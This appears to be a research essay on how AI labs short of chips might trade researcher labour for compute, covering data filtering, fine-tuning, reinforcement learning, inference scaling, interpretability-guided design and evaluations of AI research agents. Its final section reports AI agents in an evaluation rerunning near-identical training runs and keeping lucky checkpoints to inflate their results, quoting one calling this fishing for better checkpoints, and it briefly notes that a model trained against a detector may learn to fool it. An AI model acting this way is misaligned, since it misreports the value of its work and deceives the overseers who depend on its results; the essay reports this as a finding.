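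The best choice sometimes changes with scale, however carefully researchers test it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps documents resembling benchmark questions, and reports training over 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 operations. The filter was equivalent to using 2.1 times the compute on the dataset from Li and colleagues, or 4.7 times the compute on the same pool without this last filtering step. But the best strictness changed from keeping the top 3% of text at 10^20 operations to keeping the top 30% at 10^23, so a laboratory that copied the setting from the smaller run would discard nine-tenths of the text it should have kept.

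Because the change is gradual, researchers can correct for it by testing at several model sizes. The best data mixture also changes gradually with model size, so the same correction works. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more factual text and smaller shares of maths and code. When the difference in size is small, reusing the smaller model's mixture may be good enough. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture that researchers had found with a model of 8 billion parameters beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion.

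Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a large enough training run needs any filter. They trained models on small samples of Common Crawl for many passes. On a sample of 670 million tokens, small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training did better with unfiltered text than with any of the five filters tested. Larger samples required more compute before unfiltered text gave better results. They estimate that for the full 240 trillion tokens this would happen at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pre-training runs they cite.

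By this estimate, a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing would never reach the point where filtering stops helping. However, the estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it concerns basic cleaning of raw web text. Finer selection may lose its value much earlier. If the shift from 3% to 30% continued at the same rate, it would be best to keep that whole cleaner pool by about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below today's largest runs. This extrapolation is also crude, but it suggests the 2.1-fold gain could be much smaller at the frontier.

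Some of the gain may also come from matching the training data to the tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier filtering raises benchmark scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting high-quality text. The benchmark-matching filter worked best when it targeted the benchmarks used for scoring, but this targeting narrowed the model's other abilities. With a different, diverse set of targets, the filter still matched or beat the earlier ones. The compute-equivalent gains are therefore real, but they overstate the model's general improvement.

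### Post-training with a small set of examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training that trains a model on worked examples. If a stronger model wrote the examples, this is a form of distillation. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program scores the model's own attempts by checking the final answer or running the code.

Fine-tuning can take little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. It solved 50% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and 57% when the researchers made it think for longer.

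If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on the set five times, the training took about 5 × 10^18 operations, or roughly five H100-hours. That is a quarter of the compute used in the smallest data-curation test in Li and colleagues' benchmark. A laboratory could run thousands of such trials.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the gains in mathematics from fine-tuning on a thousand examples as evidence that the pre-trained model could already reason, since so few examples seem far from enough to teach it mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) makes the same argument more generally, under the slogan "less is more", and contrasts its small set of examples with large-scale reinforcement learning. If both papers are right, gains from fine-tuning depend on continued progress in base models.

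The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the examples came from stronger models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini generated the first set of reasoning chains and DeepSeek-R1 generated the set for a later version. As with DistilBERT, a laboratory at the frontier could not count on having a stronger model to learn from. It could train on its own model's correct solutions instead, but producing them takes inference compute.

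In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed post-training techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, improving prompts, adding scaffolding, choosing among several answers and generating training data. They estimated that most of these techniques improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

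The review collected published results rather than running new experiments, and each technique helped on different tasks, so multiplying the gains would be a mistake. The 1% figure is for fine-tuning before reasoning models existed, and it excludes failed attempts and the compute used in application.

### Reinforcement learning uses far more compute

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own training data. In one common scheme, each attempt at a problem gets credit equal to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from them.

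In the standard setup of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model made 768 attempts per training step, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. One step could therefore produce 11 million tokens, about twice the size of the whole s1 training set on the assumption above. The full study used more than 400,000 hours on GB200 chips, which are newer than the H100. The first tests, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours each. Promising methods then got up to 16,000 chip-hours, and the study finished with a single run of 100,000 chip-hours.

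They fitted a curve to each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after C chip-hours, and R₀ is its starting level. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A change to the training method can raise the ceiling or just help the model approach it faster.

It is easy to confuse the two in a small test. For example, suppose two methods both start at 25% and have B = 1. The quick one has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 chip-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 3,000 chip-hours.

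| Chip-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 16,000 | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| 100,000 | 49.8% | 59.0% |

A laboratory that stopped its tests at 1,000 hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that models trained with small batches and short reasoning looked better early on, but those trained with large batches and long reasoning had higher performance ceilings.

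Changing the loss function, which determines how strongly each attempt changes the model, also raised the ceiling. So did using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which took the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Finding the precision problem took careful engineering rather than a larger run, so abundant labour might produce gains of this kind. Other choices, such as how to average the loss and how to scale the rewards, mainly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues put the choice of practice problems in this group as well, although in one of their tests the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

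These ceilings are less certain than they look. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended up at about the same level and differed mainly in speed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, later than most runs with limited compute can get. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which performance keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, fits about equally well, so a short run cannot reliably show where the ceiling is.

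Extrapolation saves much less compute in reinforcement learning than in data curation. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of their 16,000-hour runs from the first half, and the end of the 100,000-hour run from its first 50,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that such predictions are highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute, but less reliable for coding and planning. A reinforcement learning test may therefore need half the compute of the run it predicts, while a data curation test can often use 2% or less.

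Testing on smaller models is the other way to save compute, and the evidence for it is mixed. The complete method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. However, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the complete method on the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly helped on Scout, so a team that tested only the smaller model might have left it out.

For a leading laboratory, 400,000 chip-hours is not a huge amount. A company with 10,000 spare chips could repeat the study in 40 hours. But if training its own model this way took 100 times as much compute, the same study would occupy those chips for more than five months.

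### Trial, search and application compute compared

The table compares the main directions. Entries with "about" are converted from estimated operations to chip-hours at roughly 10^18 operations per H100-hour, the rate achieved by the runs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The conversion is rough because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

| Direction | Trial compute | Search compute | Application compute | Measured gain | Sign of a ceiling |
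|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filtering | 26 to 7,300 H100-hours | 416 runs in one study, about 11,000 H100-hours or more | One pass of a simple classifier over the text | Up to 4.7× in compute | The best filter gets looser as runs grow |
| Mixture weights | About 0.5 H100-hours | About 100 H100-hours for 64 sources | Almost none | 3× fewer training steps | The best sources run short, and the best mixture changes with size |
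| Synthetic rewriting | About 150 H100-hours, plus the rewriting | About 7,500 to 15,000 H100-hours | About 1,700 H100-hours for 486 billion tokens | Average score from 13.8 to 15.3 | Larger rewriting models add little or nothing |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | About 5 H100-hours | Small, once a stronger teacher exists | Longer answers in use | 50% on AIME 2024 | The abilities of the base model and the teacher |
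| Reinforcement learning | 3,500 to 16,000 GB200-hours | 400,000 GB200-hours | 100,000 GB200-hours for a small model | Fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% with one change | Returns diminish within each run |

The gains cannot be compared across rows, because only the first two translate directly into compute saved. Still, the difference in search compute is large enough to matter. Experiments on mixture weights and filtering need little compute on all three measures, and a laboratory that finds a better dataset benefits in every later run. Fine-tuning on a few examples needs just as little, but what it can achieve depends on other people's compute or on earlier training. Reinforcement learning is compute-heavy, even though it is part of post-training.

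Post-training no longer takes little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early 2025 reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures are all from 2025, and only DeepSeek's is given as a share of a particular model's pre-training compute.

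A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those increases for long. If reinforcement learning started at 3.75% of pre-training compute, the laboratory could increase it tenfold by cutting pre-training by about a third. A second tenfold increase would need more than three times the laboratory's total compute for both stages. Part of the recent progress in reasoning came from this rapid expansion, so that progress is weak evidence of how fast post-training would improve if only labour grew.

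Labour might still help more than these experiments show. The ceiling in the formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues mostly trained on one collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Agents could write new problems, build new practice environments and make the checking programs harder to fool. If that raised the ceiling, some reinforcement learning research would use a lot of labour per chip-hour. But the laboratory would still have to find out which problems help, which currently requires training a model on them for thousands of chip-hours.

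## Experiments on inference-time methods and interpretability-guided design

Unlike reinforcement learning, inference-time methods need no training run to test, but a laboratory pays for the extra inference every time it uses them.

### Repeated sampling and search

In repeated sampling, a model writes many answers to one problem and a checker picks the one to submit. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is right, can be far above the final score because the checker may pick a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. A single answer is right 27% of the time. With enough samples, coverage reaches 98%, but choosing the most common answer scores only about 43%.

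Ten attempts give 61% coverage. Coverage would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope because different models tend to fail on the same problems.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability τ (tau) and wrong ones with probability f. If the system submits a random accepted answer, its chance of success after N attempts is

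S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

As N grows, S approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 27% of the time can't succeed more than 77% of the time, however many answers it writes. For a model that is right 1% of the time, the limit is 8%. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, that limit would rise to 90%.

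On hard problems, researchers gain more from a better checker than from more samples. Agents can write checking programs, so this work suits a laboratory with a lot of labour. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that for software repairs, combining generated tests with a model that judges code without running it works better than either alone. Adding more language models as judges is less reliable. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight such judges.

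Search applies the extra inference to partial answers. In Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing program explores possible moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are and spends more time on promising branches. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how well search can replace training, using agents of different sizes that played the board game Hex. Weak agents needed about 40 times more search to offset a tenfold cut in training compute. For strong agents, about 13 times more search could replace 40 times more training. Larger networks alone could not bring agents within 500 Elo points of perfect play without more search. Hex has exact rules that make it easy to work out where a move leads, but few research problems do.

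### Long reasoning chains and scaffolds

A model can also use more inference on a single attempt, usually after reinforcement learning has taught it to reason at length. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) tested four models on 57 olympiad problems, three times each. In each trial, the model could write up to 1.6 million tokens, alternately criticising and revising its proof. Given a proof strategy of at most 25 words, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 113 of its 171 trials within 200,000 tokens and in 153 within 1.6 million. With the same help, GPT-5.5's total rose only from 162 to 168.

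Without the sketch, a model must find a strategy as well as carry it out, and one long attempt may not be the best way to do both. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, solved 93 trials with four attempts of 400,000 tokens each and 77 with two attempts of 800,000, which is the same total number of tokens. A trial counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a real system would still need a checker to find the correct proof. The study's grader was another language model, which agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on 48 of 50 proofs.

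A scaffold can have a model make many attempts, give it tools, or manage what it remembers. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared independent attempts without tools to an agent that could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The comparison used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, with budgets of up to $2 per problem. Independent attempts solved more problems at every budget, even when the researchers split the agent's budget among three separate runs.

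Dong and Shigida compare methods by −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is the chance that one run succeeds and c is its cost. For example, a plain attempt with a 5% chance at $0.05 scores 1.03, while an agent with a 60% chance at $2 scores 0.46. Forty plain attempts also cost $2, and if they were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But Codeforces provides a nearly perfect checker and its problems are self-contained, whereas an agent working in a large codebase needs tools.

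Other scaffolds both improve results and reduce cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with a standard scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with one that preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% with the second scaffold when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had already found in its previous model.

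This was a very large gain without any training. But it came from fixing the standard scaffold, which had been discarding reasoning the model could have used, and a laboratory can fix that kind of mistake only once.

### How much inference replaces a larger training run

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far extra inference could make up for less training. The first four rows below give their figures, converted from powers of ten. The last row comes from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026).

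| Task | Training compute saved | Extra inference | Where the gain flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10× | 10× to 100× | Specific facts or skills the model has not learned |
| Tasks that split into steps | About 100× | 100× to 1,000× | Combining more than two techniques rarely helps |
| Code and formal proofs, with cheap checking | 1,000× to 10,000× | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | Not yet visible for code, but easier maths problems levelled off |
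| Code, with only ten submissions allowed | At most 10× | 28× | The filter stops picking the best programs |
| Graduate-level science questions | About 10× | 14× as many tokens | Scores stop rising at each level of training compute |

The third row is the most encouraging and the least certain, because it extrapolates a curve over twice the range of the data. It also depends on results being automatically checkable and failures being harmless. An agent can test thousands of versions of a short program this way, but it can't do the same with training recipes if each test requires a training run.

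For the last row, Ruiloba Portilla compared the best models at each level of training compute. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science questions, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. His summary gives a ratio of 25, but these counts give a ratio of about 14. Models trained with less compute also tend to be smaller, and if they have about a third of the parameters, 14 times the tokens is only about 4.6 times the inference compute.

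This comparison overstates the benefit of training compute, since the models also differ in age and post-training. A better comparison is between two open models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use. Across benchmarks, the larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tasks, so extra inference may be a poor substitute for training in the work a laboratory would most like to automate.

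The exchange also depends on how much the company will use the model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares the options at equal total compute, counting six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token of inference. Let R be the number of tokens a model will process in use, divided by the number it trained on. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same data, takes ten times the compute both to train and to run. If a laboratory keeps the smaller model and spends the difference on inference, it can multiply its inference by

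10 + 27/R

That is 280 times as much inference when R is 0.1, 37 times when R is 1, and about 13 times when R is 10. If matching the larger model takes 30 times the inference, the smaller one saves compute only while R is below about 1.4. R could easily exceed that for a model used to run a huge number of automated researchers, and a larger training run would then save compute.

### Research that needs few chips and use that needs many

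Inference-time research can take very little compute. Iyengar used results from 26 models and 175 agent systems without generating any new model answers, because other researchers had published theirs. Studies of long reasoning take more. One condition in the olympiad study used at most 274 million tokens per model. Assuming a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is about 5 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 55 H100-hours at the rate used earlier for data curation. That rate is for training, so the real figure could be several times higher, but it would still be well below the smallest reinforcement learning tests, which took at least 3,500 chip-hours.

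Extra inference in an automated researcher's daily work leaves fewer chips for experiments, but it can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the researcher's experiments yield something useful when it thinks for 1 chip-hour before each one, and 60% do when it thinks for 3 chip-hours.

| Compute for each experiment | Compute per useful result, short thinking | Compute per useful result, long thinking |
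|---|---|---|
| 1 chip-hour | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 chip-hours | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 chip-hours | 27.5 | 21.7 |

A laboratory short of compute should therefore reserve long reasoning for decisions about large experiments, because having every agent reason at length about everything wastes compute. This assumes that more thinking improves the choice of experiments, which results on olympiad proofs do not show.

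Agents' demand for chips is already rising. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects a compute shortage soon, particularly for agents' long-running work. Efficiency gains offset part of the rising demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

### Whether the cost fades

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, expects long reasoning to keep requiring extra compute. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer chains of reasoning, so its gains require more compute for every answer. A chart from OpenAI shows the o1 model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising from 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference compute. Ord estimates that the same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times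 more training compute.

Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, laboratories can no longer expand it without a large increase in total compute. Ord expects longer reasoning to then be the main remaining way to improve results with extra compute.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* predicted that new abilities, though often expensive at first, would soon become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. After accounting for token prices, the cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 30-fold increase in inference in about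 a year and a half to two years.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on company charts and because better training methods can make those slopes steeper. Estimates of how fast inference prices are falling are also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one collection of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year. A weighted average gave either 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether he included one threshold that an expensive early model distorted.

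The two positions can be reconciled. A customer who wants only the capability of last year's models will pay less for it, but a laboratory that always gives its automated researchers the hardest problems they can attempt may use the savings for longer reasoning, so its total compute use might not fall. Some of the price drop also comes from better chips, which don't help a laboratory whose hardware stays the same, and some comes from distillation, which requires a more capable model to copy.

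Higher spending on inference isn't always a bad sign. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. Redwood estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at which they succeed half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown. Ord suspects that the dollar cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of their tasks, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Even if Redwood is right about money, a laboratory that cannot buy more chips has to choose between using them for an agent's reasoning and using them for experiments.

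### Turning extra inference into training data

A laboratory can run extra inference once and keep some of the benefit by training on the results. Suppose a model solves a problem only once in 64 attempts. A checker identifies the correct answer, the laboratory trains the model on it and many other correct answers, and the new model solves similar problems in a few attempts. The laboratory then repeats the process on harder problems. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls the extra computation "inference-during-training". AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, improved in a similar way by learning from the moves its search selected.

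Checker errors limit this loop most on hard problems. The table assumes the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that an answer is right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A checker that produces a clean training set from easy problems accepts mostly wrong answers to the hardest ones. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers to maths problems and found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem. Formal proofs largely avoid it because a program can check every step, but no similar check exists for whether a research plan is sensible.

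Compute is another limit. If a model with 32 billion parameters solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, collecting 1,000 correct answers takes about 640 H100-hours, whereas fine-tuning on a set of that size took roughly five H100-hours. As with reinforcement learning, the model also learns nothing from problems it never solves.

Outsiders can't tell how far companies have taken the process. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the conditions for it exist, because companies increasingly train smaller models on more data and because generating text has become cheaper. He acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial.

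### From a mechanism to a new design

The best-documented attempt to use interpretability to design networks began with induction heads, a lookup mechanism studied by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). If a document mentions "Captain Okafor" and later reaches "Captain" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Captain" and makes the word that followed it, "Okafor", more likely to come next. An ordinary Transformer needs two layers for this. One layer adds information to each word about what came before it, and the next uses that information to find the match.

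Associative recall tests this ability. A model reads pairs such as "A 4, B 3, C 6" and must answer 3 when it sees B again. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Zoology* to find out why some less compute-intensive alternatives to the Transformer were worse at predicting text. They pre-trained 17 models and traced 82% of the difference to recall. A Transformer with 70 million parameters did better at recall than an alternative with 1.4 billion.

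Earlier synthetic tests had missed the weakness because they required only one lookup at a time, whereas real text requires many. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test, then added a small amount of attention where lookups were needed. This closed 97.4% of the gap with the Transformer while using less compute on long texts. Understanding the mechanism led directly to the repair, though the repaired model did not outperform the Transformer.

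Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a general procedure in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They tested tiny models on synthetic tasks, including recall and compression, and used the scores to choose combinations of network parts. To check the choices, they trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores on the synthetic tasks correlated with how well the larger models predicted text, and the best hybrids beat a modern Transformer at equal compute. Testing a design on the synthetic tasks takes very little compute, so agents could test thousands of designs, but the researchers needed the larger training runs to establish that the small tests were informative.

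In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) used synthetic tasks to develop Canon layers, which mix each word's internal representation with those of the few words just before it. This gives the model the first half of an induction head with little extra computation, where an ordinary Transformer would use a whole attention layer. In the synthetic tests, Canon layers roughly doubled models' reasoning depth. They also brought some weaker designs level with stronger ones in real pre-training of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

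Allen-Zhu argues that real training runs of that size are too noisy to separate good designs from bad ones, so he prefers synthetic tasks. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that the real runs can do little to confirm his synthetic results. Some alternatives to the Transformer already used short convolutions, which do much the same job as Canon layers. Part of his contribution was therefore to explain and extend something other researchers had found by trial and error.

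### Data, rewards and the evidence at scale

Researchers have also used interpretability to improve training without changing the network. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found directions in their internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. By measuring how far training examples pushed a model in those directions, they could flag harmful data before training on it.

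In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire trained small detectors to estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim was likely to be false, then used them to reward the model for correcting such claims. The resulting version of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original and did about as well on standard benchmarks. This method could be very useful to a laboratory short of chips, because an internal detector takes much less compute to run than a second large model acting as judge. However, a model trained against a detector may learn to fool it, so the results still need an independent check. Both studies improved behaviour rather than general ability.

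No published, controlled comparison appears to show that interpretability improved the general capabilities of a frontier-scale model. Allen-Zhu's main real-text runs used about 8 × 10^20 operations, several hundred thousand times fewer than the largest pre-training runs. Some effects depend on scale, so it is risky to assume that gains from small runs carry over to large ones. Leading laboratories may have had successes they haven't published, since they rarely explain their design choices.

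MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem with a hybrid design. Its 456-billion-parameter model, MiniMax-01, replaced most ordinary attention layers with ones that need less compute. The company went back to full attention for its later M2 model. Its researchers explained that the hybrid had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, and that its weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear only at larger scale. The small tests MiniMax relied on had not measured that ability. Other developers still release large hybrids, so the design may yet succeed.

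## Tests of AI research agents on fixed compute budgets

A laboratory that is short of chips benefits from extra automated researchers only if they choose experiments well. Several groups have tested this by giving agents a research problem and a limited number of chip-hours, then comparing the results with people's work. Agents now do well when a program can score each attempt within minutes, but much worse when they have to find a new method or decide for themselves what counts as success.

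### Choosing experiments within 40 chip-hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The first model then plans the next experiment. A run ends after 40 chip-hours of experiments or 120 hours in total. The eight tasks include curating pre-training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best attempt is the baseline.

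The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Opus 5.5's result is fairly direct evidence that research labour can replace some research compute, because better choices let it reach scores for which the expert needed more than twice the chip time. The 40 hours exclude the compute that runs the model itself, but an Opus 5.5 run still cost $282 on average, chips included, against $9,123 for an expert's.

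However, the multiplier measures speed, not how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score. Final scores relative to the expert have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Agents are therefore getting much faster at reaching results an expert could reach, but their best results are improving slowly. Each run also used a single chip for one experiment at a time, so the study provides little evidence about thousands of agents sharing a large cluster.

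None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions tuned or combined known methods. The experts invented nothing either, and 92% of their submissions tuned or combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

The best experts were more careful about noise than Claude Fable 5.1. In their first experiment, they measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that trusts a lucky result goes on to build further experiments on it, so a laboratory short of chips would waste compute on both the original run and the follow-up experiments.

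More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, though the 95% range of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. At this size the extra thinking cost more than it saved, but a full run used at most $100 of chip time. If the experiments had used ten times as much, the same thinking would have added roughly 12% to the cost, and a 1.38-fold gain would have saved well over that. This fits the earlier argument for reserving long reasoning for large experiments.

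An agent would not need to run an experiment if it could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared them with a naive guess that each score would match the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the naive guess's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. For now, models still have to run most experiments. If the current trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

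### Wasted chip time

An agent can also pick the right question but waste chip time answering it. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine tasks, using simulated chips that replay recorded training runs at their original speed. In one task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt under a stated rule. It is clear within half an hour that eight of them cannot meet the rule, and a careful schedule takes 4.0 hours on four chips. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available training runs to the end, which took 19 hours. Its answer was right and its chips were busy 93% of the time, so a manager checking only for idle chips would have noticed little wrong. The tokens cost about $2 and the chip time about $520.

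Across the models, 52% of chip time went to work needed for the answer and 22% to unneeded work, while chips sat idle for the other 26%. The median run took 1.44 times as long as a comparison schedule, and one run in fourteen took more than four times as long. Telling agents to keep every chip busy increased the share of unneeded work, and so did giving them a job scheduler. Software that made the agent write a plan first removed over 80% of the extra time. The plan listed the jobs that the question required and the early results that would make other jobs unnecessary.

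Applied to the median run, that remedy would cut 1.44 to about 1.09, allowing about a third more research on the same chips. A laboratory can get this gain only once, because waste cannot fall below zero. Ordinary research may also be less wasteful than these tasks. Pakhomov and colleagues screened 28 designs and kept only the nine where agents lost a lot of time and simple reminders did not help. Their comparison schedules also sometimes relied on information that the agents lacked, such as how long each job would take.

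Agents can also save compute by ranking ideas before testing them. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose among 15 candidate solutions at each step. Their agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it usually reached in 24. The final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the system ran small pilot experiments before choosing.

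In *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent also explores less widely as its budget runs down. The chance that it selects a research branch is proportional to Q^α, where Q is the average reward from that branch so far. The exponent α is 1/r, up to a maximum of 10, where r is the share of the budget that remains. If two branches have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the agent picks the better one 57% of the time with its whole budget left, 76% with a quarter left, and 95% with a tenth left.

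On 12 AI research tasks, this policy earned 10.3% more reward than a system that always builds on its current best result, and it made about half as many attempts. But the budget is measured in tokens rather than chip-hours. The policy probably ran fewer experiments, though each might have used more compute, so the study doesn't establish that it used fewer chip-hours.

### Asking agents for a new method

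Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a harder test, because the agent has to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to try to develop a new post-training technique better than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, though it appeared to copy earlier methods that Sol could see. Owen and Bye lower that figure to 15% after allowing for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

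Both agents made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If an agent tries a useless method ten times and reports only the best run, the method will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Someone can catch this by checking the logs or repeating the runs, but repeating them takes compute. Many agents reporting this way could therefore make the shortage of chips worse.

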